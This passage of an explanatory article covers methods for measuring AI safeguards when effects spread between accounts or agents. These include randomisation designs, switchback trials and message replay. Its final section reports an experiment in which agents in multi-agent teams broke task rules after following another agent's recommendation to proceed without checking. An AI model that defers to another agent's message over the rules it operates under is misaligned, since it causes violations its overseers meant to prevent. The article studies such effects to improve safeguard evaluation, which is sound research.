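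| Neighbours | Weight on each fully filtered account |
|---|---|
| 2 | 8 |
| 10 | 2,048 |
| 20 | 2,097,152 |

With 20 neighbours each, a trial on 100,000 accounts would most likely contain no fully filtered case at all.

A better formula would not solve this. Karwa and colleagues prove that under standard designs, every unbiased estimator of such a fixed comparison can need a sample that grows exponentially with the number of neighbours. Using fewer conditions doesn't necessarily help either. If the mapping only distinguishes "no neighbour treated" from "at least one treated", the first condition still requires every neighbour to be assigned to control.

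The EATE avoids the problem because it averages over whatever mixture of neighbours the coin flips produce. Every account contributes with a weight of 2. Interference still makes the estimate less precise, but the required sample size grows much more slowly with the number of neighbours. In simulations with 2,000 units, the error in the fixed comparison grew exponentially as the network became denser, while the error in the EATE estimate barely changed.

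The difference in means also recovers the direct effect at every level of coverage if the effects of an account's own filter and its neighbours' filters add up. This assumption fails when an attacker has a second account. An unfiltered second account helps the attacker only if the first is filtered, so the effect of filtering one account depends on whether the other is filtered.

If the developer knows the network, a different design can keep the chance of a usable assignment from shrinking exponentially as the number of neighbours grows. Karwa and colleagues give every unit a random number and select each unit whose number is lower than all of its neighbours'. No two selected units are neighbours, so the experimenter can flip a coin for each one and leave all of its neighbours untreated. With 10 neighbours, a unit has a 1 in 22 chance of being selected and treated while its neighbours are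 untreated, compared with 1 in 2,048 under ordinary coin flips. A related design compares treating a unit and all its neighbours with treating none of them. In a network where neighbours rarely share other neighbours, the chance of each condition is about 1 in 202. Developers seldom have a reliable map of which accounts are linked, so these designs may work better for teams of AI agents, whose connections are known, than for anonymous users.

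### Randomising groups or periods

Two-stage randomisation assigns a coverage level to each group, then randomly selects that share of the group's members for treatment. Hudgens and Halloran used it to define their four effects, and it can estimate all of them at the coverage levels in the trial. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change* describes such a trial in Honduras, which randomly assigned villages to different coverage levels of a health programme and then randomly chose the households that would receive it.

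A developer could do the same with business customers, whose employees rarely have access to another company's deployment. Some companies would get the filter on no accounts, some on half and some on all. If their attackers behaved like those in the first example, the three breach rates would be about 10%, 9% and 2%. The developer would see that partial coverage prevents few breaches, which a trial on half of the accounts can't show.

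A drawback of the design is that it needs many separate groups. Halloran (2024) explains in *Designs for Vaccine Studies* that the population becomes the unit of inference, so a trial has to include several populations to account for differences between them. If a trial divides 60 companies equally among three coverage levels, it has only 20 at each level, however many employees they have. *Methods for Assessing Spillover in Network-Based Studies of HIV/AIDS Prevention* adds that the design may be impossible when people's sets of contacts overlap, because researchers then can't divide them into distinct groups. Such overlap is likely on a public chat service, where an attacker can open an account in any group. The assumption of partial interference then fails, and Ohnishi and colleagues note that the estimates become biased.

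Cluster randomisation is simpler than a two-stage trial because each group gets the filter on all of its accounts or on none. If effects don't spread between groups, comparing groups with and without the filter estimates the effect of a full launch. This design needs fewer groups because it has only two coverage levels, but it can't separate direct from indirect effects, since no group contains both filtered and unfiltered accounts.

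If an account and its neighbours are spread over m clusters, the chance that all of those clusters get the filter is 1/2ᵐ, so clusters that don't match the real pattern of contact make this chance fall exponentially again. The clusters also have to match the channel through which the effect spreads. In the recommendation experiment, randomising by country limited the influence of friends on one another, but the control group still changed because the training data came from both treatment and control countries.

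Switchback randomisation turns the filter on for everybody in some periods and off for everybody in others, in random order. No attacker can switch to an unfiltered account while the filter is on, so evaluators can estimate the effect of a full launch without knowing who is linked to whom. They can also use this design when there is only one group.

The main danger is carryover, in which one period's treatment affects the next period's outcome. Suppose there would be 100 breaches a day if the filter were always off and 20 if it were always on. If attackers who meet the filter wait until it is off, they might add 30 breaches to each unfiltered day. The measured fall would then be 110, from 130 to 20, instead of 80. Carryover can also hide part of the effect, for example if accounts suspended on filtered days stay suspended on unfiltered ones.

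Han and colleagues extend exposure mappings to include past treatments, and show that carryover makes interference harder to deal with. If outcomes depend on the current day and the two before it, a day shows what permanent filtering would do only if the filter was on for all three. When a coin flip decides each day whether the filter is on, this happens on one day in eight. Switching the filter less often produces more such days but leaves fewer independent periods to compare, so unrelated changes, such as a new attack that appears during a filtered week, affect the comparison more.

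### Replaying a message between agents

In a team of AI agents, one agent may read another's output before acting. A safeguard on the agent that produced the output can therefore change what the other agent does.

Influence of this kind is hard to isolate in people. Aronow and colleagues describe an experiment by Nickerson in which canvassers visited households with two registered voters and urged whoever opened the door either to vote or, as a placebo, to recycle. Comparing the housemates who didn't come to the door between the two groups shows whether the appeal to vote spread. But the two groups are different people in different homes, and the comparison doesn't show whether housemates copied the other person's decision or heard about the appeal itself. Bhadra and Schweinberger (2025), in *Causal Inference Under Network Interference*, call the first mechanism contagion and the second spillover,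 and explain that data from a single point in time can't distinguish contagion from an unobserved cause that affects both people.

With AI agents, an experimenter can save the first agent's work and give copies of the second agent different messages. Zhu (2026), in *SwarmSafe-Delta*, did this with four language models on simulated office tasks such as approving a payment. The earlier agents in the team ran once and produced a recommendation. The last agent then chose among three actions: check a requirement and proceed, proceed without checking, or do nothing. It made this choice with the real message, with a neutral placebo in the same format, and with no message. Software then carried out each choice in two versions of the task, one in which proceeding directly was harmless and one in which it broke a rule. For teams of four agents, the results were:

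| | Real message | Placebo | No message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the rule in the risky version | 21.4% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| Completed the harmless version | 96.5% | 65.9% | 55.9% |

The real message raised violations by 16.4 points compared with the placebo. Everything before the message was identical, so this increase can't be due to differences in the teams' earlier work. The violation rate without a message was low partly because the last agent more often did nothing.

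Messages could also make the last agent safer. In 12 other tasks, only the earlier agents knew how to check the requirement. Receiving their message raised the share of risky tasks completed safely from 14.6% to 88.7% and cut violations from 10.0% to zero. Zhu built these tasks to depend on the message, so the results show that the method can detect a benefit, but not how often communication helps in practice.

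In a follow-up with 959 messages, the effect depended heavily on the content. When the message recommended proceeding directly, the last agent broke the rule in 218 of 219 cases, compared with 21 when neutral text replaced the message. When the message recommended checking first, the agent broke the rule in none of 713 cases, compared with 39 with neutral text. Receiving a message is thus a treatment with very different versions, and its average effect depends on how often each version occurs. Claude Sonnet 5 never recommended proceeding directly, and its messages didn't change its violation rate. Because each model read only messages it had written itself, the experiment can't show whether some models are more easily influenced by messages than others.

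The replay is an imperfect control because the last agent's choice is partly random. Across three runs with identical prompts, the action changed in 14 of 192 cases. This randomness affects counts of the violations that a safeguard prevents. In the follow-up, hiding the message reduced violations by a net 178 cases out of 959, or 18.6 points. It removed 209 of the 218 original violations but led to violations in 31 cases that had been safe before. A success rate based only on the removed violations would be 96%, which leaves out the 31 new ones.

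Zhu also tested two instructions as safeguards for the last agent. Telling it not to treat recommendations as authoritative reduced violations by 9.4 points but also reduced the share of harmless tasks completed by 17.7 points. Telling it to check requirements before acting reduced each by 8.9 points.

The same method could measure how a safeguard on one agent affects another agent. A tester would run the first agent with and without a filter, save both messages, and give each to the second agent with and without a filter of its own. Repeating the runs would average out the randomness. Comparing the four results would then give the first filter's indirect effect on the second agent and any interaction between the two filters. But the second agent makes only one choice in Zhu's experiment. In a longer exchange, its reply would change what the first agent wrote next, so the tester would have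 to rerun both agents from that point.
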